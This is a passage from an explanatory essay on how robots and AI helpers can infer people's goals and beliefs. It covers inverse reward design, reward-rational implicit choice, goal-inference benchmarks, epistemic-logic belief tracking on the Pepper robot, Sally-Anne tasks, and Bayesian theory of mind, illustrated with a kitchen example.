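A robot that treats Ana's statement as the goal will repeat any mistake in it, but it can instead treat the statement as evidence about the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this for engineers, who often state a goal by writing a reward function that scores what the robot does. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and penalizes it for crossing grass. The robot then comes across lava, which she never considered. Her function therefore gives lava an arbitrary score, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

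Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to choose a reward function that produces good behaviour in the environment she has in mind:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

Here *w̃* is the reward function the designer wrote, *w\** is the one she really wants, and *M̃* is the environment she had in mind. *ξ* is a path the robot might take, and *φ*(*ξ*) lists its features, such as how much grass it crosses. The distribution *π* gives the probability of each path for a robot that follows *w̃*. The expectation is how good the robot's behaviour in *M̃* would be by the designer's standards. As before, β measures how reliably she chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each reward function she might really want.

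The same reasoning applies to Ana's vase. Suppose the vase is on the counter, and Ana can say either "clear the counter" or "clear the counter and mind the vase". The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to her caring about the vase. The values are again made up. If she cares, the short instruction is worth 5 to her and the long one 9. If she doesn't, they are worth 10 and 9, because minding the vase slows the robot down. With β = 0.5, she would give the short instruction with probability 0.12 if she cared and 0.62 if she didn't. After hearing the short instruction, the robot lowers its probability that she cares to 0.16.

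But suppose there was no vase in the kitchen when she spoke. Both instructions would have led to the same behaviour, so the robot can't tell from her choice of the short one whether she cares about vases. If her flatmate puts one on the counter the next day, the robot should still assign a probability of 0.5 to her caring about it. A sensible starting probability would be higher, since few people want their vases broken.

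This uncertainty protects the vase only if the robot accounts for it when planning. A robot that maximizes expected reward behaves as if the average of the possible reward functions were the right one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robot choose the path that did best under the worst of a sample of plausible reward functions. In their simulations, the training maps contained dirt and grass, and 5 per cent of the squares in the test maps were lava. Their robot entered the lava less often than one that took the reward function literally, even when both had to rely on raw sensor readings with no label for lava. The method worked less well when the designer had based her reward on a program that classified terrain as dirt, grass or target, and that sometimes classified lava as the target.

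Because the robot is cautious, it avoids pleasant surprises as well as dangerous ones. The tests show that the method can work when designers make the mistakes it assumes, but they involved no human designers, so they don't show whether real designers make those mistakes.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* extended the approach from reward functions to almost anything a person does around a robot:

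$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

This is the noisy-rational rule with two additions. *C* is the set of things the person could have done, and *c\** is what she did. The grounding function *ψ* maps each option to robot behaviour, which the reward function *r* can score. The word "implicit" in the title refers to choices that people make without seeing a list of options.

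If Ana switches the robot off, for example, her other option was to let it carry on. *ψ* translates "off" into the robot stopping where it is, so the robot learns that she prefers this to whatever it was about to do. If she says "do not go into the water", the robot could comply by standing still, but she could have asked for that and didn't, so it should probably go round the water. The state of a room can also be evidence. If a carpet beside a well-used path is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. The robot can therefore learn a standing constraint that nobody has mentioned.

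The robot can combine several kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, and it can choose which kind to ask for. In the paper's experiments, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons between two behaviours became more useful later. The weak point is *C*, because the robot cannot see which options the person considered. If it gets them wrong, it may misread what she did.

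Both models also assume a lot about what the person believes. Inverse reward design allows her to be wrong about where the robot will end up, but the robot has to know which environment she had in mind. The grounding function *ψ* has a similar problem. Suppose Ana says "get the tea from cupboard A" without knowing that her flatmate has moved the tea. If *ψ* translates her words into what would really happen, she appears to have sent the robot to a cupboard she knew had no tea in it. To make sense of her choice, the robot has to allow for her false belief.

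Later work extended the approach. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) kept the assumption about designers and had the robot ask the designer questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan addressed false beliefs in two 2024 papers. One used theory of mind to detect mistakes in a stated objective, and the other looked for plans that require as few questions to the user as possible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats even preferences as evidence. People construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference can reveal something about these without being what the AI should ultimately serve.

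### Studies of incomplete instructions

Wan and colleagues tested whether a program follows instructions better if it first infers what the person is trying to do. They used HandMeThat, a set of text-based household scenes in which a person works on a task for a while, then stops and asks the robot for help. The robot gets one attempt. They trained three versions of a small language model. The first predicted actions directly from the scene and the instruction. The second first predicted the robot's task, such as handing over a particular book. The third first predicted the person's subgoal, such as having all the books in the box, and used that to predict the task. They had considered inferring the person's overall plan, but this is usually intractable, so the model predicts only the part the person wants help with.

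The table shows the percentage of scenes in which each version succeeded, with the results for people doing the same task.

| Difficulty | People | Straight to actions | Task first | Subgoal, then task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the instruction is clear | 100 | 77.7 | **89.0** | 72.0 |
| 2: her earlier actions settle it | 80 | 55.3 | **74.0** | **74.0** |
| 3: her choice of words also matters | 40 | 36.3 | **52.3** | **52.3** |
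| 4: nothing in the scene settles it | 30 | 38.3 | 42.7 | **51.0** |

Predicting the task helped the model at every level. Predicting the subgoal as well helped only at level 4, where, for instance, any fruit would complete a picnic but the person may prefer apples. At level 1, it made performance worse. Wan and colleagues think the extra step used up capacity that the model needed to plan its actions. But the model's accuracy in identifying the right object also fell from 93 to 82 per cent, so guessing at the person's purpose seems to have led it to misread instructions that were already clear.

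At levels 3 and 4, the trained models did better than people in all but one result, which suggests that they had learned which goals the benchmark tends to contain. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had no such training, scored no higher than 36 per cent on the ambiguous levels with any of the prompts the researchers used. In one case it passed a radish to someone making soup, which counted as a mistake because the benchmark did not link radishes with soup, although some cooks would.

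*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) looks at goals that go unstated because the person is wrong about the situation. In its example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to pay by credit card at the end of the month, but it pays immediately from her current account, which leaves her with overdraft fees.

Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 planning problems in five domains, such as stacking blocks and operating planetary rovers. Each problem was a file for planning software that listed the objects, the starting situation and the goals. They deleted one to five goals from the robot's file and added two to four false facts to the person's beliefs about the starting situation. They then gave language models both versions of the situation, the robot's remaining goals, and the plan the person expected the robot to follow. The models had to name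 all of the person's goals. This was difficult because the expected plan would make many facts true, and the models had to tell which ones the person wanted and which were side effects.

Qwen3.5-27B did best on the rover problems, finding 75 per cent of the missing goals and giving the complete list in 52 per cent of cases. On the block problems, Gemma-4-26B found 33 per cent and gave the complete list in 13 per cent of cases. None of the models generated questions unprompted, but the researchers had requested an answer in a single step, which made questions unlikely.

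In a second experiment, the models had to ask questions first. Another language model, which knew the true goals, answered as the person. With otherwise identical prompts, the share of complete lists rose from 13 to 42 per cent for Gemma on the block problems but fell from 52 to 37 per cent for Qwen on the rover problems. The share of answers with at least one invented goal rose for both models, from 17 to 33 per cent for Gemma and from 11 to 36 per cent for Qwen.

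It is unclear how much of this was due to the models, because the simulated person sometimes listed all the goals, which removed the need to infer them, and sometimes made false statements, such as that the robot's list was already complete. A real user might be either more or less helpful.

### Requests to robots

*Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot can help without being asked. A robot arm photographed a table before and after a person moved something, and a model that processes images and text then chose the robot's next step. In one task, the person put a number into an unfinished sum and the robot had to supply the number still missing. In another, the person put down a peeler and the robot had to move the potato to the cutting board.

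Liu and colleagues distinguish explicit requests, which specify what the robot should do, from implicit requests, which leave some of that open. One of their implicit requests, "Work together with the human to complete this equation," states the goal outright and leaves only the robot's action implicit, so an implicit request can express an explicit goal.

Over 120 trials, the robot responded appropriately 95.0 per cent of the time with no request, 95.8 per cent with an explicit one, and 90.8 per cent with an implicit one. These differences were not statistically significant. But each of these scenes had only one sensible next step. In another 60 trials there was nothing useful to do, for example because no number on the table would complete the sum. The robot correctly waited in 77 per cent of these trials with no request, 60 per cent with an implicit request, and 50 per cent with an explicit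 one. A request seems to have made the robot more likely to act when it should have waited.

Wording also mattered. In a sorting task, the robot took "same kind of item" to mean an identical object and often did nothing. Changing the phrase to "same category" reduced these errors from 28 in 60 trials to 6.

### What should a helper serve?

A helper that knew all of Ana's goals, stated and unstated, would still have to decide what to do when they conflict with her words or her welfare. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could serve. To see how they differ, suppose that late one evening Ana says "get me the tea from cupboard A" after her flatmate has moved the tea to cupboard B.

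| Target | What the helper does | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Goes to A and finds no tea |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Gets the tea from B |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Brings the strong tea she usually picks |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and well informed | Brings decaffeinated tea, if she would choose it once she knew that strong tea keeps her awake |
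| Interests | What is best for her | Brings decaffeinated tea even if she would still choose the strong one |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by her standards or society's | Leaves the last tea bag because it belongs to her flatmate |

Gabriel uses "intention" for what Ana means the helper to do, which is close to the purpose behind an instruction. Bratman used the word for a plan that Ana herself has settled on.

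The usual objection to serving instructions is that a machine may take them too literally, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Serving intentions avoids this, but *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, notes that people can intend things that are irrational or harmful. Revealed preferences have similar problems. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), someone may click on a link without valuing or benefiting from it. Preferences can also be adaptive, when people have learned to want only what they can get. Informed preferences are meant to correct such mistakes, but someone has to decide what counts as a correction.

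*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed or unethical, and it treats serving them as a possible step towards serving values. But *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. A household robot could check what Ana said and what she meant much more easily than it could check whether it had done what it morally ought to do.

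### Taking people at their word

People have good reasons to want a robot that acts only on what they say. Ana can predict what it will do, so she can plan around it. She has consented to what she asked for, but she may not want a robot to study her movements and act on its conclusions. If something goes wrong, she can compare her words with what the robot did, but it is harder to say who made the mistake if the robot acted on a guess about what she really wanted.

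The experiments give this view some support. Inferring a purpose made Wan and colleagues' model worse at following clear instructions, and the models in Sikes and Sreedharan's study added goals the person did not have. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* warns that a robot with the wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. It also says that letting robots adapt to their users takes control away from designers, which may be acceptable in a home robot but not in a self-driving car.

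Standing constraints are the main difficulty for this view. Ana agreed only to a clear counter, so a robot that breaks the vase because she didn't mention it has both surprised her and acted without her consent. Longer instructions would not solve this, because nobody can list everything they take for granted. Leahy and Siu observe that even experts describing their own work leave out parts that have become automatic.

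How much a helper should infer probably depends on what it is inferring. It can assume standing constraints quite freely, since going round a vase that Ana doesn't care about wastes only a few seconds. It should use her purpose to interpret an unclear instruction, but it needs a better reason to depart from a clear one. If the kettle is broken, for example, the robot can tell her so and offer the saucepan. When its only evidence is her behaviour, it can reasonably act if the next step is obvious and easy to undo. It has the least evidence for a wish she hasn't formulated, and then it is better to offer tea than to bring her a cup, because she can still decide she doesn't want one.

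## What a model of beliefs alone can do, and what it leaves out

A robot can learn a good deal about what Ana believes without guessing what she wants. It saw that she was out when her flatmate moved the tea, so it can work out that she still thinks the tea is in cupboard A. A belief-only model tracks what another person believes in this way but has no variable for what that person wants. Some of the most thorough models of this kind use dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how people's beliefs change as events happen, whether or not they see them.

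Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, put such a model into a Pepper robot. Their work is a strong argument for tracking beliefs, because the robot kept track of people's beliefs about one another's beliefs and sometimes offered information nobody had asked for.

### Beliefs as possible worlds

In this logic, a possible world is one way the relevant facts might be, such as the tea being in cupboard B. Each person has an accessibility relation, pictured as arrows between worlds. A person's arrows from the actual world lead to the worlds that person thinks they might be in. The example of Ana's kitchen has only two worlds. The tea is in B in the actual world, but Ana's only arrow from the actual world leads to a world where the tea is in A. Her flatmate's arrow loops back to the actual world, because he knows where he put the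 tea.

A person believes a statement if it is true in every world her arrows lead to:

$$(M, w) \models B_i\,\varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad (M, v) \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } v \text{ with } (w, v) \in R_i$$

Here *M* is all the worlds and arrows together, *w* is the world we start from, and *R<sub>i</sub>* is the set of person *i*'s arrows. The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true at the world on its left, and the belief operator *B<sub>i</sub>* is read as "*i* believes that". If Ana had arrows to both worlds, she would believe only that the tea is in one cupboard or the other.

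The operator can be applied to its own results. To check whether the flatmate believes that Ana believes the tea is in A, the robot follows his arrows and then hers. However, beliefs in this logic are all or nothing. Ana cannot be 90 per cent sure of something, so the robot would need to add probabilities to calculate expected utilities.

### The Sally-Anne task

Psychologists often use the Sally-Anne task to test whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where Sally believes the marble is. The correct answer is the basket. Bolander (2018), in *Seeing is Believing*, notes that children under four generally fail. Researchers now give similar questions to language models.

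Dissing and Bolander staged the task with two people, A and B, who moved coloured cubes between lidded boxes. Cameras tracked the people and the markers on the cubes, and software converted the images into events such as "A puts the red cube in box 1". After each event, the program makes two copies of every world and applies the change to only one of them. The arrows of anyone who saw the event stay among the changed copies. The arrows of anyone who missed it lead from the changed copies to the unchanged ones, where everything is as they last knew it. The program then discards any worlds that the arrows can no longer reach from the actual one.

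| State | What has just happened | Where the red cube is | Where A believes it is | Where B believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*<sub>0</sub> | A and B have entered | In no box | In no box | In no box |
| *s*<sub>1</sub> | A puts the cube in box 1 | Box 1 | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| *s*<sub>2</sub> | A leaves | Box 1 | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| *s*<sub>3</sub> | B takes the cube out | In no box | Box 1 | In no box |
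| *s*<sub>4</sub> | B puts the cube in box 2 | Box 2 | Box 1 | Box 2 |

The first three states each contain a single world. The second world appears at *s*<sub>3</sub>, when B does something A cannot see. Someone can now ask Pepper, "Where does A believe the red cube is?" The program searches for every box *x* that makes *B*<sub>A</sub> In(red cube, *x*) true, and Pepper answers that A believes the cube is in box 1. If someone asks where the cube is, Pepper answers box 2.

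The model has to represent who can see whom. Bolander shows that if the description of Anne's move already includes the fact that Sally misses it, the model gives the right answer for the usual story. But in a shorter version, where Sally stays in the room and watches, the model still attributes a false belief to her. Bolander solved this by making "Sally sees Anne" one of the facts that can be true or false in a world, so the same description of the move works whether or not Sally is there.

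The Sally-Anne task tests a first-order false belief, which is a false belief about the physical world. A second-order false belief is about what someone else believes. Dissing and Bolander invented a task to test this with three people:

1. A, B and C all see that the cube is in box 1, and then A leaves.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C moves it back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves it to box 2, and leaves again.

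A and B both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2. But A did not see B move it, and knows that B did not see A move it, so A believes that B thinks it is in box 1. B makes the same mistake about A. The robot, Pepper, answered correctly when asked where A believed the cube was and where A believed that B believed it was. The researchers had worked out the story on paper, then acted it out in front of Pepper without programming anything specially for the story.

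Second-order beliefs can matter to a helper. If Ana's flatmate wrongly thinks she knows about the tea, he will see no need to tell her, so the robot may have to.

### How well Pepper did

Fifty people who were unfamiliar with the robot took part in 25 runs of the Sally-Anne task, and Pepper identified the false belief correctly in every run. In most runs, however, someone had to repeat at least one action because the cameras had missed it, usually when a cube moved so fast that its marker blurred. The results therefore support the claim that the logic gives the right answer once the robot has the right list of events, but they do not show that Pepper could keep track of what people do in an ordinary kitchen, where objects have no markers and people won't repeat their actions for the robot.

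In *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2020) criticize logic-based systems as brittle when the input is noisy. Their own system combines video from several cameras. It assumes that a person believes a room is still as she last saw it.

Another limitation of Pepper's model is that it cannot represent a person changing her mind when Pepper tells her she is wrong. In the standard logic, a truthful announcement removes every world in which it is false. Suppose A thinks the cube is in box 1 and then hears that it is in box 2. This removes the only world she considered possible, leaving her with no arrows. By the definition of belief above, she now believes every statement, including contradictions, because she has no possible world left in which a statement could be false. Dissing and Bolander suggest using plausibility models, which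 also rank worlds by how likely a person finds them, so that she can turn to a world she had thought less likely. Pepper's model also assumes that the robot itself is never mistaken.

### How Pepper chose what to tell people

Dissing and Bolander gave Pepper two ways of offering information. In the first, a person says, "I have come to pick up object *c*." Pepper then checks whether there is a box that contains *c* without the person believing that it does:

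$$\mathrm{In}(c, x) \wedge \neg B_i\,\mathrm{In}(c, x)$$

The robot Pepper tells the person where the object is if she does not already know, and otherwise says nothing. She has stated her goal, so Pepper only has to work out what she believes.

In the second case, the person says nothing and reaches for a box *b*. Pepper takes this to mean that she wants one of the cubes she believes to be in it. It looks for cubes that she wrongly believes are there:

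$$\neg \mathrm{In}(x, b) \wedge B_i\,\mathrm{In}(x, b)$$

For each of these, Pepper says, "If you are looking for cube *c*, it is now in box …". The goal is implicit, and Pepper relies on a fixed rule about what reaching means. Dissing and Bolander say that handling someone who is searching requires "an additional intention recognition layer", and that their version is very simple. They describe these announcements as illustrations and report no results for them.

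If Ana reached for cupboard A, the second rule would have Pepper say that the tea is now in B. That would help if she had come for tea, but Pepper would say the same thing if she had come for coffee or a cloth. By saying "if you are looking for", Pepper leaves Ana to compare the message with what she wants. This is a sensible way to handle not knowing her goal, and it takes her only a moment when one thing has moved. But if her flatmate had rearranged the whole cupboard, she would have to listen to a list.

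Dissing and Bolander open their paper by imagining an office robot that annoys employees by telling them where things are when they already know, or when they "are not even looking for" them. Tracking beliefs lets the robot avoid the first problem. To avoid the second, it has to know what the employee is looking for, but Dissing and Bolander deal almost entirely with beliefs and leave desires and intentions to future work.

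Yuan and colleagues' video system uses a similar shortcut. In scenes filmed by a single camera, it treats the object nearest the line of a person's pointing arm as the one he plans to use. In one of their examples, Alice has to decide whether to give Bob a nearby empty milk carton or a full one further away. If Bob is pointing at the empty carton, he may not know that it is empty, in which case Alice should probably give him the full one. But this assumes that he wants milk, and if he is collecting cartons for recycling, she should give him the empty one.

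### Why beliefs are not enough

A belief does not predict an action unless we add something about what the person wants. We can see this by trying to remove her utilities *u* from the noisy-rational choice rule. To predict her action *a* from her beliefs *b* alone, a robot has to average over everything she might want:

$$P(a \mid b) = \sum_u P(a \mid b, u)\,P(u \mid b)$$

A belief-only model lacks the last term, the probability that she has those utilities given her beliefs. Suppose Ana is 90 per cent sure that the tea is in A and equally sure that the sugar is in B. With the same values as in the earlier example, she walks to A with probability 0.88 if she wants tea and 0.12 if she wants sugar. If the robot assigns a 90 per cent chance to her wanting tea and 10 per cent to her wanting sugar, it should expect her to walk to A with probability 0.80. If those chances are reversed, the probability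 falls to 0.20, even though her beliefs about the cupboards are the same.

Even when a belief seems to predict behaviour by itself, the prediction also relies on an assumed desire. If Ana believes that the kitchen is on fire, we expect her to leave because almost everyone wants to avoid being burned, and we assume this desire without noticing. A firefighter with the same belief would go in to put the fire out.

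Versions of the Sally-Anne task differ in whether they depend on what Sally wants. Dissing and Bolander ask where Sally believes the marble is, which depends only on her belief. Yuan and colleagues describe the version that asks where she will look for it, which also assumes that she wants it back. If she wanted her coat instead, she might not look in the basket or the box.

Knowing only what a person believes also gives a robot no reason to step in. Ana is probably wrong about dozens of things in her flat, such as how many clean forks are left, and most of these mistakes will never affect her. A robot that corrected every one would be very annoying. She might also prefer to keep some of her false beliefs. If her flatmate has hidden a birthday present for her in a drawer she thinks is empty, the robot should not correct her.

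Belief tracking is still necessary. Dissing and Bolander point out that without a model of beliefs, Pepper could not determine what to announce, even if it had correctly recognized the person's intention.

A robot that ignores desires can also be wrong about beliefs. Bolander mentions in a footnote that if Sally knew Anne wanted the marble for herself, she might suspect that Anne had taken it while she was out, and be less sure that it was still in the basket. The task implicitly excludes this reasoning, and so does Bolander's model. But people do reason this way in real kitchens. If Ana knows that her flatmate likes to keep the tea next to the kettle, she may guess that he has moved it there, even though she didn't see him do it.

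### Tasks that supply the goal

Someone who works on belief tracking could reply that the goal is often known in advance. In epistemic planning, which uses this logic to plan actions, someone other than the planner has to supply the goal. *From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots* (Bolander, 2023) defines a planning task as a starting state, a set of possible actions and a formula that states the goal. The planner has to find actions that make the formula true.

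Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, give the example of a woman who asks a robot to help her find her glasses. The robot adopts her goal, which is that she should know where they are, and could plan to find them and tell her their location. If she finds them first, considering her point of view lets the robot recognize that the goal has already been reached. Otherwise, it might tell her that the glasses are in her hands. The robot needs to work out only what she knows, because she has already said what she wants.

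In *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024), a person and a robot sort cubes into boxes they cannot see into. When the person returns with a cube, she may not know what the robot did while she was away. The work builds on an earlier planner that assesses whether a person's false beliefs would harm the task. The robot can therefore use the shared task to determine which mistakes matter and what the person is trying to do.

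The reply holds for settings like these, where a person has asked for help with one thing or joined a task whose purpose does not change. It holds less well in a home, where Ana may start making tea, notice a spill, and look for a cloth. A robot that still assumed she was making tea would misinterpret her next steps.

Görür, Rosman and colleagues found in *Toward Integrating Theory of Mind into Adaptive Decision-Making of Social Robots* that most models of human plans assume that the robot or the experimenter knows the person's goal, and several also assume that people always accept help. As counterexamples, they note that a person may look at an object without wanting it, or may want it but not trust the robot to pick it up. In the second case, knowing the person's goal is not enough for the robot to decide whether to help.

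For each action the person might be carrying out, their proposed robot estimates whether she is making progress, needs help, or has some other aim. If she refuses an offer of help, the robot may conclude that it guessed the wrong action or that she wants to do it by herself. In a first test, part of the system identified the state of an action with 94 per cent accuracy. But the researchers had generated the test data from their own model, so the result shows that the program is consistent but is little evidence of how real people behave.

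### Adding goals to belief models

Bolander's 2023 talk listed "goals/intentions" and attention among the open questions for epistemic planning, along with letting agents recognize one another's goals while they coordinate. Planning with beliefs and knowledge alone is already difficult. For some classes of problem, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

Other researchers had already started to combine reasoning about goals with reasoning about beliefs. Shvo, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemic Plan Recognition*, treated inferring a person's plan and goal as a theory-of-mind problem and showed how existing epistemic planners could solve it. The robot in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, which helped Alice when someone had moved her soup bowl, used their method. It had a list of goals that Alice might have. When she took out the can of soup,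 the software ran its planner twice for each goal and inferred that she wanted to make soup.

Unlike Dissing and Bolander's robot, this one can distinguish a false belief that matters to Alice from one that does not. But it can choose only from the goals on its list. If Alice has taken out the soup to throw it away because it is past its date, Pepper may still tell her about the bowl. The physical demonstration was also limited. People judged videos of the robot, for which the researchers had scripted its arm movements so that it appeared to handle objects.

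More recent systems work in less restricted settings. *GOMA* uses a language model to infer the person's goal from her actions and messages, unless someone has already given the robot the goal. In *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), robots without direct communication infer one another's goals from what they observe. But Shen, Hu and Zhang say in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* that researchers have paid little attention to how an agent should use a recognized goal to decide when and how to help.

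### Desires and beliefs in young children

Dissing and Bolander's robot tracks false beliefs but does not represent desires. Children seem to understand desires before they understand false beliefs. Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997) tested whether infants understand that another person may like different food than they do. An experimenter tasted crackers and raw broccoli in front of children aged 14 or 18 months. She looked delighted by one and disgusted by the other, then held out her hand and asked for some. Most of the children themselves preferred the crackers. When the experimenter had enjoyed the broccoli, the 14-month-olds still tended to offer her crackers, while about seven in ten of the 18-month-olds who responded gave her broccoli. Ted Ruffman and colleagues (2018) later re-examined the task and questioned whether it shows that children this young understand differences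 in desire.

Henry Wellman and David Liu (2004) tested 75 children, aged from almost three to six and a half, on tasks that used short stories and toy figures. Five of the tasks formed a scale.

| Task | What the child learns | Question | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different desires | A man likes the snack that the child does not | Which snack will he choose? | 95% |
| Different beliefs | A girl wants to find her cat and thinks it is somewhere other than where the child guessed | Where will she look? | 84% |
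| Knowledge | A girl has never seen inside a drawer | Does she know what is in it? | 73% |
| False belief | A plaster box contains a toy pig, and a boy has not looked inside | What does he think is in it? | 59% |
| Hidden emotion | A boy is upset but does not want to show it | How does he feel, and how does he try to look? | 32% |

Eighty per cent of the children fitted the scale exactly, meaning that a child who passed one task also passed all the easier ones. In a later study by Wellman and colleagues, children in Beijing found the knowledge task easier than the one about different beliefs, but the desire task was still the easiest.

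The first two tasks both ask the child to predict an action. In the second, the experimenter has to mention that the girl wants to find her cat, because the child could not predict where she will look from her belief alone. The experimenter also tells the child what the man in the first task likes, so passing that task does not show that a child could work out his desire from his behaviour.

The infants' task in the helping study by Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, described earlier, is harder because nobody told them what the man wanted. They had to use his belief about the toy to work out why he was tugging at the empty box. A robot following Dissing and Bolander's rule for reaching would handle only the case where the man was mistaken, by telling him where his toy was. If he already knew, the robot would say nothing, since he had no false belief to correct.

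The evidence for this ability is weaker than the original percentages suggest. The results for 16-month-olds in the same study were in the same direction but less clear. Cristina Crivello and Diane Poulin-Dubois (2018) repeated the task with 18-month-olds and did not reproduce the original finding. Renée Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Victoria Southgate replied that changes in procedure may explain failures to replicate studies of this kind. This is possible, but if small changes remove the effect, it is harder to be confident about what caused it.

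Beate Priewasser, Josef Perner and colleagues (2018) offered a different explanation of why infants might help in this way, which they call teleology. They propose that young children consider what a person has good reason to do, given how things really are, and do not need to think about his beliefs. If a man comes back to find that his toy has been moved, he has good reason to get it, so the child fetches it for him. But if he stood by while someone moved it, then turned to the other box, he appears to be doing something else, so the child helps him with that.

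The two explanations make different predictions if the man tugs at a third box that has never held the toy. A false belief about the move would not lead him to look there. A child who tracks his beliefs should then help him open that box, while a child who thinks only about his reason to get the toy might still fetch it. Priewasser and colleagues argued from their experiments that teleology explains children's helping better. If they are right, toddlers can be useful helpers with something close to the theory of mind "restricted to purpose" that Premack and Woodruff considered for their chimpanzee. Some computer models of goal inference also leave out false beliefs.

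## Inferring beliefs, desires and plans from behaviour

A program that can predict what a person will do from what she wants can also be run backwards, to infer what she probably wants from what she does. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared this to vision, which researchers sometimes call inverse graphics because a viewer has to recover a scene from an image, while a graphics program produces an image from a scene. Similarly, an observer has to recover a person's goal from the actions she planned to achieve it.

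Their 2009 model inferred only goals. It assumed the person knew where everything was, much as the teleological account of children's helping considers only how things really are. The tea in Ana's kitchen is now in cupboard B. If she walked to cupboard A, a robot with this model would conclude that she wanted coffee and could never discover that she was wrong about the tea. Later versions added beliefs, so a program could consider both explanations.

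### From the situation to the action

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, call their fuller model Bayesian theory of mind. It starts with an account of how a mind produces behaviour:

1. The situation determines what the person sees. She sees whatever is in her line of sight and nothing behind a wall.
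2. What she sees changes what she believes. She starts with a probability for each way the world might be and updates these by Bayes' rule.
3. Her beliefs and desires determine what she does. She faces a POMDP, in which she weighs what she might gain against the effort of getting it, and she picks actions by the noisy-rational choice rule.

The observer then uses Bayes' rule to go from the action back to its causes. For a single action, the equation is

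$$\Pr(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1, D) \times \Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0) \times \Pr(P \mid S) \times \Pr(B_0, D, S)$$

The left side is the probability of one complete explanation of the action *A*. An explanation consists of the person's beliefs *B*, her desires *D*, her percepts *P* (what she sees) and the situation *S*. Her beliefs include those she started with, *B*<sub>0</sub>, and those she had after looking, *B*<sub>1</sub>. The symbol ∝ means that the observer rescales the results so that all the explanations add up to 1. The factors on the right, starting from the end, are as follows:

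- Pr(*B*<sub>0</sub>, *D*, *S*) is the prior, or how probable this combination was before she acted. If Ana drinks tea most evenings, the robot can give tea a higher prior.
- Pr(*P* | *S*) is the probability that she sees this in that situation. If she is standing in front of an open cupboard with coffee in it, she will almost certainly see the coffee.
- Pr(*B*<sub>1</sub> | *P*, *B*<sub>0</sub>) describes how her beliefs change. If she thought the tea was in A and finds only coffee there, she should now expect the tea to be in B.
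- Pr(*A* | *B*<sub>1</sub>, *D*) is the probability that someone with these new beliefs and these desires would act as she did.

Dissing and Bolander's robot has something like the two middle factors, because it works out what people have seen and updates its record of what they believe, but it has nothing like *D*. When the observer sees a series of actions, Baker and colleagues repeat the calculation at each step, assuming that the person's desires stay the same but her beliefs can change.

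The prior can matter as much as the behaviour. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), which presents an earlier version of the model, describes a student, Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and wanted the book so badly that he came anyway. This explanation would be more plausible if he had turned up at midnight on a Saturday. If he is holding a book due back the next day, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the return box.

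### Two steps in the kitchen

In a small version of this calculation for Ana, we ignore the cloths and assume that each cupboard holds one drink. Ana knows this, but she may be wrong about which drink is in which cupboard. The robot knows that the coffee is in A and the tea is in B. It does not know which drink she wants or where she thinks each one is, so it gives all four combinations the same prior. If she thinks the drink she wants is in A, she opens A with probability 0.9. Otherwise she opens A with probability 0.1.

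| What she wants | What she thought at the start | Before she acts | After she opens A | After she sees the coffee and leaves for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea in A, coffee in B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Tea | Coffee in A, tea in B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Coffee | Tea in A, coffee in B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Coffee | Coffee in A, tea in B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

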